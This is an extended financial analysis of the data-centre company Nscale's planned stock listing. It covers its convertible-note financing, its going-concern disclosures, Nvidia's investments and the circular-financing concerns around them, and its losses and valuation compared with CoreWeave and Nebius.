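A convertible note is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares, or that converts automatically at an agreed event such as a stock market listing. Investors buy these notes from a company that is about to list because they expect to get its shares for less than the public will pay.

The press reported terms in early September, before the parties had signed, so the final terms may differ. According to Forkast, the notes would convert at a double-digit percentage discount to the listing price, and at a company valuation of no more than $30 billion. The American hedge fund Third Point was to lead a group providing up to $1.5 billion. Nvidia committed $2 billion, which made it the largest contributor to the financing.

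Suppose the discount is 20% and the listing values Nscale at $20 billion. The holders then receive shares as if the company were worth $16 billion, so $1,000 of notes converts into shares worth $1,250. If the listing values Nscale at $40 billion, a 20% discount would give a valuation of $32 billion, so the lower $30 billion limit applies. The same $1,000 then converts into shares worth about $1,330.

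On the first set of assumptions, $3.1 billion of notes would turn into nearly $3.9 billion of shares. The extra $775 million would come at the expense of the other shareholders, including anyone who buys in the listing. In exchange, Nscale received the noteholders' money months before it could sell shares to the public.

Converting the notes into shares would also help Nscale borrow. If all $3.1 billion was part of the September debt, conversion would reduce that debt from $5.5 billion to $2.4 billion without using any of Nscale's cash. The notes remain debt until then, so postponing the listing to 2027 delays new money and also leaves Nscale with more debt while it tries to persuade lenders to finance Monarch.

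### At least $30 billion more

Nscale needs at least $30 billion more in debt and equity to provide the capacity Anthropic has ordered. It wrote in its September filing that nobody had committed to provide the financing, and Rijo described it as still missing in mid-November.

The $30 billion is more than five times Nscale's total debt at the end of September and nine times all the equity it had raised through March. Nscale has arranged several billion dollars of loans in a year, but most were for Microsoft's sites or smaller clusters. No loan in the table is larger than $1.85 billion.

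A $3 billion share sale would cover a tenth of the money needed, before deducting the banks' fees. Nscale has not promised to spend the proceeds on Monarch. Rijo quoted the filing's statement that they would go to "general corporate purposes", which include data-centre projects, software development and operating expenses.

But raising equity also lets a company borrow. If lenders provide 80% of a project's cost, each dollar of equity supports four dollars of loans. The $3 billion would then support $12 billion of loans, and the combined $15 billion would pay for half of the Anthropic capacity. To pay for all of it, Nscale would need $6 billion of equity and $24 billion of loans.

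Lenders want that equity because it makes the repayments smaller relative to the rent. On the loan terms assumed earlier for Monarch, 8% over six years, borrowing $24 billion instead of $30 billion would cut Nscale's repayments by about $1.3 billion a year. Anthropic's rent could then fall somewhat short of the maximum, for example because of breakdowns, without putting the repayments at risk.

On paper, Nscale's cash at the end of September plus a $3 billion share sale would come to about $6.6 billion, enough to cover the $6 billion. But Nscale also needs that money for Texas, Narvik and Sines, for its operating losses and possibly for its purchase of Anyscale.

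The cost of the loans depends on how lenders judge Anthropic's credit. Each extra percentage point of interest on $24 billion would cost Nscale about $160 million a year. Lenders may also want to see the power plant running before they advance most of the money. Nscale would then need more equity at the start of construction.

A listing would also give Nscale access to a wider range of debt, according to people familiar with the plans cited by Eastmoney in December. A listed company publishes regular accounts, and lenders can use its share price to estimate each day how much shareholders would lose before lenders lost anything. Both make it easier to sell bonds to investors who would not lend to a private company.

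Other neoclouds also depend on borrowing. In September the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn began covering Nscale's listed competitors with a recommendation to sell. According to 金融界, it warned investors not to take the companies' sales growth for granted, because that growth was closely tied to the availability of funding. The warning applies especially to Nscale, which has financed a smaller share of what it has sold than its competitors have.

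### The going-concern discussion

Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they are a going concern, meaning that they can pay their bills for at least the next year. Under US accounting rules, management first asks whether known conditions raise substantial doubt about this. If they do, it asks whether its own plans remove the doubt, counting only plans it will probably be able to carry out. It can count on spending less, but generally not on raising money that no one has committed, because outsiders decide whether to provide it.

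According to 金融界's account of the September filing, Nscale's management first found substantial doubt about the company's ability to continue as a going concern, because its forecast funding needs relied on debt and equity that nobody had yet committed. It then concluded that it could deal with the risk by delaying or reducing capital spending. In other words, Nscale told investors that it could pay its way for a year without the uncommitted funding, provided it built less or built more slowly.

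That conclusion is plausible. Nscale's operating loss was $837.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If it had stopped building at the end of September and kept losing money at that rate, its cash would have lasted more than three years. Interest, loan repayments and bills for equipment already on order would shorten that considerably, but construction is clearly what could use up the money within a year.

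In the amended filing of 12 November, Nscale wrote: "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth." Dobler (2026), in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weiteres Geld*, reported that the company needed this financing for 2027. Eastmoney described this as a change from an earlier statement that existing resources would last at least 12 months. Both statements could be true if the earlier one assumed that Nscale would cut its spending and the later one assumed that it would build on schedule. Dobler also noted that Nscale had ordered chips for Anthropic, and such an order is usually harder to postpone than spending that is only planned.

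Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the listing, according to people who spoke to the press. The savings can do little to help finance Monarch, because Nscale's product and technology expenses, which would include many of its engineers, were only $51.3 million in the first half of the year.

Large savings would have to come from construction, where Nscale has few projects it can safely postpone. It could delay the second and third buildings at Monarch without losing any TCV, because no customer has signed for them. But for the same reason, those buildings probably account for little of the spending planned for the next year.

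Slowing down at Microsoft's sites would save more, but it would endanger the existing loans. The lenders for Narvik and Texas expect to be repaid from Microsoft's rent. If Nscale delivered late, the rent would start late, and the lenders could stop advancing money for the remaining equipment. Nscale would therefore have good reason to finish those sites first.

That leaves Anthropic's building, which needs the most money and has the least financing. Nscale could probably survive the year if it postponed the building, but it would risk losing its largest contract, because Anthropic may terminate it if Nscale fails to raise the money or to open the site on time.

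Management's answer to the going-concern question is therefore more reassuring for Nscale's existing lenders than for someone buying shares because of the TCV. Delaying construction would preserve cash to repay debts, but Nscale can earn the full TCV only if it builds everything it has promised. Cancelling the Anthropic building would also become more expensive with each month of work. In September Nscale had mostly prepared the ground there, but by the middle of 2027 it could have hundreds of generators and many chips to pay for.

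## What part does Nvidia play?

Nvidia supplies Nscale's AI chips, owns more than 5% of its shares and agreed in September 2026 to invest another $2 billion. It has also guaranteed up to $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations in Texas, and the two companies have a $1.2 billion capacity lease. Critics of the AI industry's finances object to this kind of arrangement, in which a supplier pays for part of its customer's purchases.

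### The only chip supplier

Nvidia is the only supplier of GPUs for Nscale's data centres, 金融界 reported, citing the September filing. Nscale could not easily switch to another chip maker because its largest customers have ordered particular Nvidia systems. Nvidia does not have to give Nscale priority for chips, special prices or early access to new models, according to a passage of the November filing that Dina quoted.

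In November, Nscale still had about 411,000 chips to install. At roughly $100,000 each, the price implied by the planning documents for Monarch, they would cost about $41 billion. The total is probably lower, since some are older, cheaper models. Nscale's customers pay fixed rents, so unless Nscale and Nvidia have already agreed on a price, a 5% increase in chip prices would cost Nscale about $2 billion, as much as Nvidia agreed to invest in September.

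Nvidia could also deliver late. It would have some reason to favor Nscale, which owes it so much money, but if chips ran short it would have much larger buyers to supply first.

### Nvidia's shares and convertible notes

Nvidia joined Nscale's Series B round in September 2025, according to Bloomberg, and invested again in the SAFE a week later. In the Series B, Nscale also gave Nvidia warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The warrants took Nvidia's stake above 5%, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026). At the March valuation of $14.6 billion, 5% of Nscale would be worth $730 million.

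Nvidia's shares in Nscale carry no votes. Rijo found that after the listing, Nvidia would be the only holder of non-voting shares, and every other share would have one vote. Nvidia therefore could not vote to remove a director, for example. Its influence over Nscale comes from its chips and money.

The September financing made Nvidia a much more important investor. 杨 reported that under an agreement dated 15 September, Nscale was to sell $2.1 billion of convertible notes to investors and another $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* that the total ten days later was $3.36 billion, slightly less than the $3.5 billion Nscale had wanted.

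Nscale's first public filing disclosed only $1 billion from Nvidia. The November filing put Nvidia's commitment at $2 billion, so the other $1 billion was presumably part of the $2.1 billion for investors in general. Other investors provided at most 40% of the money, though in September their share had appeared to be about 70%. The difference matters to anyone who took the financing as a sign of confidence from investors with nothing to sell to Nscale.

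Nvidia's stake will grow if its notes convert into shares. On the terms the press reported before the signing, $2 billion converted at the $30 billion valuation limit would buy about 6% of Nscale and bring Nvidia's total to more than 10%. If the notes converted at a $16 billion valuation, as in the earlier example of a discounted listing, Nvidia would own about 15%. Both totals exclude any new shares sold to the public.

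### The capacity lease and the Texas guarantee

It is unclear from public accounts whether Nvidia or Nscale is the tenant under the $1.2 billion capacity lease. 金融界 described it only as an agreement between the two companies. Nvidia is more likely to be the tenant, because Nscale's business is renting out capacity and the two had already planned to run 4,600 chips in Britain through Nvidia's cloud service. At the price Microsoft pays at Narvik, $1.2 billion would rent about 10,000 chips for five years.

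If Nvidia is the tenant in the $1.2 billion lease, it is selling chips to Nscale and then paying to use them. The lease would make up only about 1% of Nscale's total contract value (TCV). If Nscale is the tenant, the lease is a cost and does not belong in TCV.

The guarantee covers a leased facility in Ward County, the site of Nscale's Texas campus. If Nscale defaulted on the lease, Nvidia would have to cover its obligations, up to $860 million. Without the guarantee, a landlord might hesitate to commit a large site for years to a young company that is losing money. Meanwhile, Nvidia can sell the chips for the campus.

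The guarantee may also have reassured the lenders who financed the chips in Texas, but it cannot be the only reason they lent. Nscale's loan in Madison County, North Carolina, also received an investment-grade rating, and 金融界 mentioned no Nvidia guarantee there.

### Following one dollar

Suppose Nvidia buys $1 of Nscale's notes and Nscale spends the money on Anthropic's building at Monarch. According to the planning documents, AI chips account for about two-thirds of the cost of the campus, so about 66 cents goes on chips. Nscale may buy them inside servers from a company such as Dell, which keeps some of the money for its own work, but most of the 66 cents reaches Nvidia.

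Nvidia records that money as sales. It does not record the original $1 as an expense, because it exchanged the cash for a note that it expects to be worth at least as much. Its accounts therefore show new sales and a new investment, although the only money involved so far is its own.

Borrowing makes the effect larger. If lenders provide 80% of the project's cost, Nvidia's $1 supports $4 of loans, and Nscale can spend $5, including about $3.30 on chips. Most of the money Nvidia receives then comes from the lenders, but they might not have lent it without Nvidia's $1.

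Anthropic's rent first covers the running costs and repays the lenders. Whatever is left belongs to Nscale's owners, who by then will probably include Nvidia, its notes having converted into shares. If all goes well, the rent will have paid for the chips, and Nvidia will have profited from both selling them and investing in Nscale.

If the rent goes unpaid, Nvidia may lose its $1 but keeps the money from the chips. It still gains overall if its profit margin on the chips is above about 30%. The lenders bear most of the loss. Nvidia therefore has good reason to support projects that a cautious lender would turn down, so its involvement does not prove that a project is sound.

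Critics call this pattern circular financing. They worry that it makes demand for chips look stronger than it is, and that everyone involved would lose money at the same time if demand for AI computing fell sharply. In that case, Nvidia could lose sales, its Nscale shares could lose value, and it could have to pay the landlord in Texas.

The practice goes far beyond Nscale. 金融界 put the total value of AI investments, financing arrangements and partnerships involving Nvidia at more than $750 billion. It cited analysts who compare them with the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when interconnected deals hid the real risks and about a third of the institutions failed. The comparison is loose, because savings and loans were risking government-insured deposits, while Nvidia is mostly risking its own profits.

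### The central banks' concern

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, described circular financing in *Progress and peril*, the opening chapter of its 2026 annual economic report. It defined the term as chip makers and hyperscalers taking stakes in AI developers or neoclouds, which in turn commit to buying chips or computing power for several years. BIS was describing the whole industry, months before Nscale's public filing, but Nvidia's relationship with Nscale fits the definition closely.

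BIS was mainly concerned that companies typically disclose little about the terms of such deals, and it saw "risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times". Two lenders could then each believe they can seize the same servers, and they may discover the conflict only when the borrower fails. BIS also pointed to data centres that outside companies build and lease to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. It found that these arrangements together account for a sizeable share of the industry's financing and expected revenue.

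BIS warned that if the hyperscalers cut their spending, many of their suppliers would lose revenue they need to repay debts. Investors who could not tell which companies were exposed might then stop lending to sound companies as well. BIS noted that lenders were already demanding somewhat more interest from some AI companies, even while share prices still reflected expectations of large gains.

Nscale's filings support part of this concern. Nvidia's share of the September financing doubled between one filing and the next, and it remains unclear who is leasing to whom in the $1.2 billion lease. But there is no sign that Nscale has pledged the same chips twice. Its convertible notes are unsecured, 杨 reported, so Nvidia and the other noteholders have no claim on particular servers that could conflict with a lender's. A stock market listing would also require Nscale to disclose more than it does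 as a private company.

### How much of Nscale's business is circular?

Defenders of these deals point out that the money for the computing ultimately comes from customers. Microsoft, which accounts for 42% of the August contract total, does not need Nvidia's help to pay. Microsoft also supplied most of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so "circular financing" is a poor description of most of that year's business.

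Anthropic depends more on Nvidia than Microsoft does. *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026) cites Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, as saying that Nvidia had invested $189 billion in 2026, of which $172 billion went to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia is therefore financing both Nscale and the customer behind 43% of Nscale's total contract value (TCV). Anthropic has large sales of its own, so Nvidia's money does not necessarily cover much of the rent. Anthropic's building is also the one for which Nscale still has to raise at least $30 billion.

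The share is smaller across Nvidia's whole business. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said that AI developers funded by Nvidia would account for about a quarter of its business next year, according to 金融界. Some of its other customers may be neoclouds buying chips to rent to the same developers.

Defenders also say that suppliers often finance their customers in industries that need expensive equipment. Dell also finances Nscale, and like Nvidia it invested in the October 2025 SAFE. The practice is common but can still be risky. Makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to young network companies in the late 1990s and took large losses when many of those companies failed.

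Nvidia's financing inflates demand only if the chips would go unsold without it. While Nvidia can sell everything it makes, its investment in Nscale mainly changes who gets the chips. Without that investment, Microsoft and Anthropic would presumably still want the computing power and would rent it from someone else. If chips became plentiful, the same investment could create sales that Nvidia would not otherwise make, which would make its sales figures a less reliable measure of demand.

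The last argument in Nvidia's defence is that its contribution is small. Its $2 billion is less than 7% of what Nscale still needs for Anthropic's building alone, and about 5% of the likely cost of the chips Nscale has yet to install. Lenders and other shareholders will have to provide nearly all the rest, and they can judge the projects for themselves.

But the $2 billion matters more than its share of the total cost suggests. If the notes convert, it could support $8 billion of loans, at the ratio in the one-dollar example. Nvidia also provided about 60% of the September financing, which was larger than any equity round Nscale had completed. Nscale might have found another investor, but it fell slightly short of its target even with Nvidia's money.

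### After Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia for 33 years, resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its amended prospectus. Nvidia said he was leaving with immediate effect and gave no reason. Kress became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent successor. The new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board expected Nvidia's operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption, but he did not mention its investments.

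Garfinkle wrote that Huang had been "dealmaker and guarantor" for the neoclouds, and one venture capitalist told her that those dependent on Nvidia's money could be in serious trouble. Dina's *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Kress was expected to rein in Nvidia's financing. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered* (2026) carried the same forecast. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* singled out Nscale and Firmus.

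Nvidia was becoming more cautious while Huang was still in charge. In August it reportedly paused some agreements to share revenue with AI cloud companies, though it did not confirm how many (Holloway, 2026, *Nvidia Pauses Some Revenue-Sharing Deals With AI Cloud Firms*). His departure may therefore have sped up a change already under way.

Nvidia's signed commitments to Nscale should be safe. The last $1 billion of the September financing was due on 16 November, four days after the resignation, and a new chief executive cannot simply cancel that agreement or the Texas guarantee. But Nvidia has not publicly promised any money for Monarch. Another guarantee like the one in Texas could persuade lenders to finance Anthropic's building, and Nvidia now seems less likely to offer one.

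Rolfes thought GPU prices might fall if Nvidia invested less. A 10% drop would save Nscale about $4 billion on the chips it has yet to install, twice what Nvidia agreed to invest in September, while Nscale's customers would still owe the agreed rents. But the chips Nscale already owns would be worth less as collateral for its loans. If market rents fell too, Anthropic would have more reason to cancel any capacity that arrived too late.

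## What does Nscale earn and lose, and what is it worth?

Nscale took in $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026 and lost $1.69 billion. In September it hoped for a valuation of about $35 billion, which depends almost entirely on what it might earn once it finishes its data centres.

### Revenue and losses

Nscale's revenue grew from $19.1 million in 2024 to $33.0 million in 2025, then to $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. According to EconoTimes, Nscale attributed much of the latest increase to chips in Portugal and Norway that began operating during those six months.

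| Period | Revenue ($ million) | Net loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 10.4 | 368.9 |
| First nine months of 2025 | 21.3 | 433.3 |
| First half of 2026 | 140.6 | 1,020.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 (by subtraction) | 166.9 | 671.8 |
| First nine months of 2026 (preliminary) | 307.5 | 1,691.9 |

金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026) gave the nine-month totals as third-quarter results, which makes the quarter's loss look two and a half times as large as it was. Subtracting the first-half figures from those totals leaves third-quarter revenue of about $167 million and a loss of about $672 million.

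Nscale therefore had more revenue in the third quarter than in the whole first half. It lost about $4 for each dollar of revenue, compared with more than $7 in the first half. But its quarterly loss grew from an average of $510 million in the first half to $672 million. Nscale expects to keep losing money while it expands, according to *Nscale founder Josh Payne in line for $350m payout after US float* (Young, 2026).

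### Why the service cost more than it brought in

Nscale's cost of revenue, which is what it spent to provide its services, was $189.6 million in the first half of 2026, or $1.35 for every dollar customers paid. For a neocloud, this cost is mostly rent, electricity and the people who run the machines. The $189.6 million excludes depreciation, the gradual write-off of chips and other equipment, so the full cost was higher.

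One likely reason is that Nscale starts paying for a site before the site earns anything. Young reported that Nscale rented 48 of its 55 running megawatts and owned the other 7. Suppose a landlord hands over a building on 1 January, and Nscale spends $10 million a month running it. The customer accepts the chips on 1 June and pays $30 million a month from then on. By the end of June, Nscale has spent $60 million and earned $30 million. In the next six months it spends another $60 million and earns $180 million.

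The figures Rijo took from the prospectus fit this explanation. Cost of revenue was 67 cents per dollar of revenue in 2024, when Nscale was small, and about $1.67 in the second half of 2025, when it was preparing new sites. It then fell to $1.35 as those sites opened. The drop is encouraging, but two half-years are too few to tell how far the ratio will fall.

### Cash costs and accounting charges

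Nscale also spent $51.3 million on product and technology in the first half. This spending and the cost of revenue together exceeded revenue by about $100 million, a tenth of the net loss. The other $920 million would include depreciation, administration, employees' share awards, interest, and changes in the value of financial instruments.

Nscale's operating loss for the nine months, which includes depreciation but not interest or other financial items, was $837.5 million. The remaining $854 million of its net loss came from outside its operations. At least $183 million of that must belong to the first half, because the first-half loss alone was larger than the nine-month operating loss.

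Interest can account for only a little of the $854 million. Nscale owed $137.4 million at the end of June, so even at 15% a year, half a year's interest would have been about $10 million. It borrowed billions in the third quarter, but by the end of September it had owed much of that money for only a few weeks.

A more likely cause is the rise in Nscale's own value. Suppose an investor holds a warrant to buy a share for $10, and the share's value rises from $12 to $50. The warrant's value rises from at least $2 to at least $40. If accounting rules treat the warrant as a liability, the company records a loss of about $38, even though it pays out no cash. Nscale had given Nvidia warrants and had sold investors a SAFE and convertible notes, all of which can produce such losses.

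Such a charge uses no cash, but it reflects a real loss to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the business when the warrant holder buys in. Depreciation, by contrast, reflects money that Nscale or its lenders have already spent on chips, and Nscale will need more cash to replace them if it wants to stay in business.

The operating loss is therefore a better guide to the business than the net loss. It was $67.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, about a sixth of that period's net loss. A year later it was 12 times as large and made up half of the net loss.

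### From $14.6 billion to $35 billion

Investors valued Nscale at $14.6 billion in March 2026. Early press reports about the listing put the target valuation at about $25 billion, and by September it was about $35 billion. *FT Alphaville*, the *Financial Times*' markets blog, said this looked "heroic" for a company with so little history, according to The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026).

Nscale's total contract value (TCV) had grown even faster. The March valuation was 38 cents per dollar of TCV at the end of 2025, while a $35 billion valuation would be 34 cents per dollar of TCV at the end of August. Anyone who accepted the March price and thought the new contracts were as good as the old ones could therefore defend the higher target. But the largest new contract was with Anthropic, and Nscale had not financed the building for it.

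Part of the increase would also be new cash. Investors agreed in September to provide $3.36 billion, and Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion in the listing. If the $35 billion included the shares issued for both, this cash would account for up to $6.36 billion of the $20 billion increase.

Josh Payne, Nscale's founder, would receive shares worth up to $350 million if the company met its targets between 2028 and 2032. Young reported that the award is about 2.5% of Nscale's share capital, which implies a company worth $14 billion, close to the March valuation. At a $35 billion valuation, a 2.5% stake would be worth $875 million. Forty per cent of the award depends on the share price, another 40% on how much computing capacity Nscale deploys, and the rest on other operational targets. Payne could earn the capacity portion by building data centres on time, even if they lose money.

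### How many times its sales?

Investors often compare a company's value with its yearly sales, particularly when it has no profits. For Nscale, the ratio depends almost entirely on which sales figure they use.

| Sales used | Yearly sales | $35 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue | $33.0 million | 1,061 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $281 million | 124 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $668 million | 52 |
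| Active TCV in November, divided by 5.7 years | $1.1 billion | 31 |
| All contracts running at once | $18.1 billion | 1.9 |

金融界 reported a multiple of about 50 based on first-half revenue, but that revenue gives a multiple of 124. Third-quarter revenue gives about 50, but that quarter had not ended when the article appeared.

The multiple falls by more than half between the first half and the third quarter simply because Nscale opened more capacity. A multiple based on past sales is therefore a poor measure of a company growing so fast. The last row has the opposite problem, since it counts sales from data centres Nscale has not yet built.

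### CoreWeave and Nebius

CoreWeave and Nebius run the same kind of business as Nscale and are already publicly traded. Nebius expects revenue of $3 billion to $3.4 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%*. 金融界's *AI算力繁荣遭遇顶流大V质疑* (2026) put CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue at $2.575 billion.

| | Nscale | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $0.67 billion (third quarter, times four) | $10.3 billion (second quarter, times four) | $3.0–3.4 billion (2026 forecast) |
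| Debt | $5.5 billion (September) | about $28 billion (estimate) | $8.5 billion, long-term only (August) |
| Company value | $35 billion (target) | about $46 billion (early 2026) | about $56 billion (August) |
| Value divided by sales | 52 | 4.5 | about 18 |

The CoreWeave debt figure is an estimate based on its second-quarter net interest cost of $640 million, assuming an average rate of 9%. CoreWeave's multiple is approximate because its market value is older than its sales figure. Nebius's value comes from The Energy Mag (2026), which put it at about $48 billion before the shares rose 17% in a day.

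Nscale's third-quarter sales would support a value of about $12 billion at Nebius's multiple, but only $3 billion at CoreWeave's. A buyer at $35 billion would be assuming that Nscale will grow much faster than either company. Nscale does have more room to grow. If CoreWeave earned about $12 million a year per megawatt, roughly what Nscale earned from its running capacity in the third quarter, it would need some 850 megawatts to produce its sales. That is 15 times what Nscale had running at the end of August, but less than the total it has running or under contract.

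Nebius also shows that a neocloud can grow quickly with smaller losses. It lost $190.4 million from continuing operations in the second quarter, but would have made a profit without $259.7 million of depreciation and amortisation and $102.5 million of share awards. Nscale cannot count on the same result, since its cost of revenue exceeded its revenue even before depreciation. Nebius still needs a lot of outside money, because it plans to spend $20 billion to $25 billion on construction and equipment this year, about seven times its expected revenue.

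CoreWeave was much further along than Nscale when it listed in March 2025. Its 2024 revenue was $1.9 billion, so its $23 billion valuation was about 12 times sales. It also had about $15 billion of remaining performance obligations. Its 2025 revenue was about $5.1 billion, some of it from contracts signed after the listing, so at most about a third of that $15 billion became revenue in the first year.

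CoreWeave had delays too. In November 2025 it cut its revenue forecast for the year by about $150 million because an outside developer was late with a data centre. The customer agreed to a later end date, so the contract kept its full value. CoreWeave could absorb the shortfall easily because it was only about 3% of yearly sales, but Nscale has few sites in service to make up for a late one.

### The case for paying $35 billion

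Nscale's revenue in the first nine months was 14 times that of a year earlier, and most of its capacity had yet to open. Customers have already signed contracts for that capacity. In documents it showed investors, Nscale estimated that the contracts would bring in $18.1 billion of revenue and $13.6 billion of adjusted earnings a year, The Next Web reported. Adjusted earnings usually leave out depreciation, interest and tax. The $35 billion target is less than three years of those earnings.

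Buyers are also competing for computing power. Nebius raised on-demand rental prices for some chips by about 20% from 1 October, its second increase in three months, and CoreWeave said it was signing contracts at higher prices. Arkady Volozh, Nebius's chief executive, told analysts that the company could sell all the capacity it plans for 2027 at current terms but was choosing not to. He put annual rents at $20 million to $25 million per megawatt for medium-term contracts and twice that for contracts of up to six months.

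Nscale has already given up some of this advantage. Its $18.1 billion works out to about $13 million per megawatt a year, compared with $16 million for Anthropic's rent. Customers normally pay less per year for a longer commitment, and Nscale needs long contracts to borrow against, so it may well have made a sensible trade. But even if rents keep rising, Nscale cannot raise its prices on this capacity until the contracts end.

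Nscale would benefit on sites it has not yet rented out. One more gigawatt at $20 million per megawatt would bring in $20 billion a year, more than all its existing contracts together. This is why its 10-gigawatt power pipeline matters to the valuation. A company with electricity available in 2028 could charge a high price for it if competitors were still waiting for grid connections. However, Nscale would first have to spend more than $50 billion to equip that gigawatt.

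Stock-market investors had also been willing to pay for future growth. The Information's *Why CoreWeave Is The Best Neocloud Buy* called CoreWeave the most advanced neocloud, yet its shares had stalled for a year while those of Nebius and the Australian company IREN soared. If investors preferred neoclouds with more growth ahead, Nscale had reason to expect a high price.

### Redburn's case for selling

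The brokerage Redburn advised investors on 21 September to sell CoreWeave and Nebius. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave and Nebius Just Got Sell Ratings* pointed out that Redburn criticized the business model, whereas other critics had mostly called the shares expensive. Redburn did not rate Nscale, which had no listed shares, but most of its argument applies to Nscale too.

Redburn thought that a favourable point in the cycle had inflated neoclouds' profits and share prices. Computing capacity is scarce now, so rents are high, but companies are building a lot more of it. Redburn considered Nebius riskier than CoreWeave, because Nebius's shares had risen about 167% in 2026 and, in its view, already reflected the best possible outcome for computing prices. It thought CoreWeave's shares had less far to fall, but that the possible gain still did not justify the risk.

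Redburn's main evidence came from lenders, who it argued had begun to charge for risks that shareholders were ignoring. It cited an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, a data centre connected with the software company Oracle. Investors were trading the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Someone who can buy an existing loan at a 10% discount has little reason to make a similar new one at full price. If Nscale had to accept the same discount to raise the $24 billion it might borrow for Anthropic's building, it would have to promise to repay about $26.7 billion.

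Redburn was also worried about the hyperscalers, which have signed leases for data centres that are not yet open and do not count these commitments as debt on their balance sheets. Redburn thought that including them made the companies' finances look more stretched and could limit how much more computing they order. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, estimated that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, including nearly $1.2 trillion of leases that have not started and more than $1.5 trillion of promised purchases. Burry did not accuse anyone of fraud, and the total is a sum of future payments, not losses.

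This is a bigger risk to Nscale's new orders than to its existing ones, because a hyperscaler that wanted to cut spending would probably stop signing leases before it tried to break one. But Nscale needs new customers for the rest of its power pipeline, and that future business is a large part of what an investor would be paying for at a $35 billion valuation.

Redburn was less negative about six companies, which it rated neutral. Most of them are bitcoin miners that are turning their sites into AI data centres. Redburn also liked property trusts that own data centres. Much of their value is in land, buildings and power, which last longer than chips. Nscale has some of these assets, but it also owns chips, and most of the money it still has to raise is for more chips.

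Other analysts disagreed with Redburn. *Neocloud Stocks Fall as Selling Extends After a Week of Research Notes* (Moadel, 2026) reported that another research firm reached the opposite verdict on the same shares that week. *Nebius Slides 3% Despite Rosenblatt's New Buy Rating; CoreWeave Slips* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Nebius shares kept falling after the brokerage Rosenblatt recommended buying them in October.

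### Margin, interest and delay

If Nscale delivers everything it has sold, and takes in the $18.1 billion in revenue a year for six years, adjusted earnings of $13.6 billion a year would be 75% of revenue. By this rough calculation, Nscale would have to keep running costs to about 25 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.35 in the first half of 2026.

Nscale has to pay for its equipment from those earnings. Its 461,000 running and contracted chips would cost $46 billion at about $100,000 each. The servers would cost $68 billion at The Information's rate of $50 billion per gigawatt. Neither estimate includes buildings or power plants, so $60 billion is a reasonable assumption for the whole investment. Writing it off over six years costs $10 billion a year. If Nscale borrows 80% of the money at 8% and repays it in equal instalments, interest averages $2.4 billion a year. That leaves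 an average profit of $1.2 billion a year before tax.

| Change to the assumptions | Average yearly profit before tax ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Adjusted earnings are 80% of revenue | 2.1 |
| Adjusted earnings are 65% of revenue | –0.6 |
| Interest rate is 6% | 1.8 |
| Interest rate is 11% | 0.3 |
| Every site opens six months late | 0.9 |

Nscale's profit depends most on its margin and the cost of its equipment. If running costs took 35 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 25, Nscale would lose money even with every data centre full. If the equipment cost $46 billion, Nscale would make a profit of about $4.1 billion a year, but at $68 billion it would lose about $500 million a year.

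An 11% interest rate would take most of the profit, and CoreWeave's accounts suggest that this is a real risk. Interest equaled about a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter. The same share of Nscale's $18.1 billion would be $4.5 billion, which would turn the $1.2 billion profit into a loss of about $900 million. But CoreWeave is still borrowing for sites that earn nothing yet, so its interest should be a smaller share of revenue if it stops expanding.

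Delay looks less serious in the table because the delay case includes only six months of extra interest, about $1.9 billion spread over six years. This assumes that every customer waits. If Anthropic cancelled, Nscale would lose $7.4 billion of yearly revenue.

Without any of these changes, Nscale would earn about $7 billion before tax over the six years, a fifth of the $35 billion target. The rest of the value would have to come from new contracts or from renting out the chips after the first contracts end. If customers paid half the original rent for two more years, Nscale would collect about $9 billion after running costs, more than its profit from the original contracts. Redburn's caution is more persuasive at $35 billion, because the signed contracts alone do not support that price even if Nscale fulfils them on time.

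## Why was the listing put off until 2027?

On 3 December the press reported that Nscale was considering a listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March. Unnamed sources cited by Eastmoney said the date could still change and might even move forward. The report also gave the most direct explanation for the delay, which was that Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, while investors had suggested $16 billion to $19 billion.

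### The steps of a US listing

| Step | What happens | Nscale's date |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft | The regulator's staff read the draft prospectus and send questions | 17 February 2026 |
| Amended drafts | The company answers and revises the text | May, June and August |
| Public Form S-1 | Investors and the press can read the prospectus | 18 September |
| Public amendment | The company updates its figures | 12 November |
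| Price range | The company says how many shares it will sell and at roughly what price | not yet |
| Investor meetings | Managers present the company, and banks collect orders | not yet |
| Clearance | The regulator declares the registration statement effective | not yet |
| Pricing | The company and its banks fix the price, and trading starts, usually the next day | not yet |

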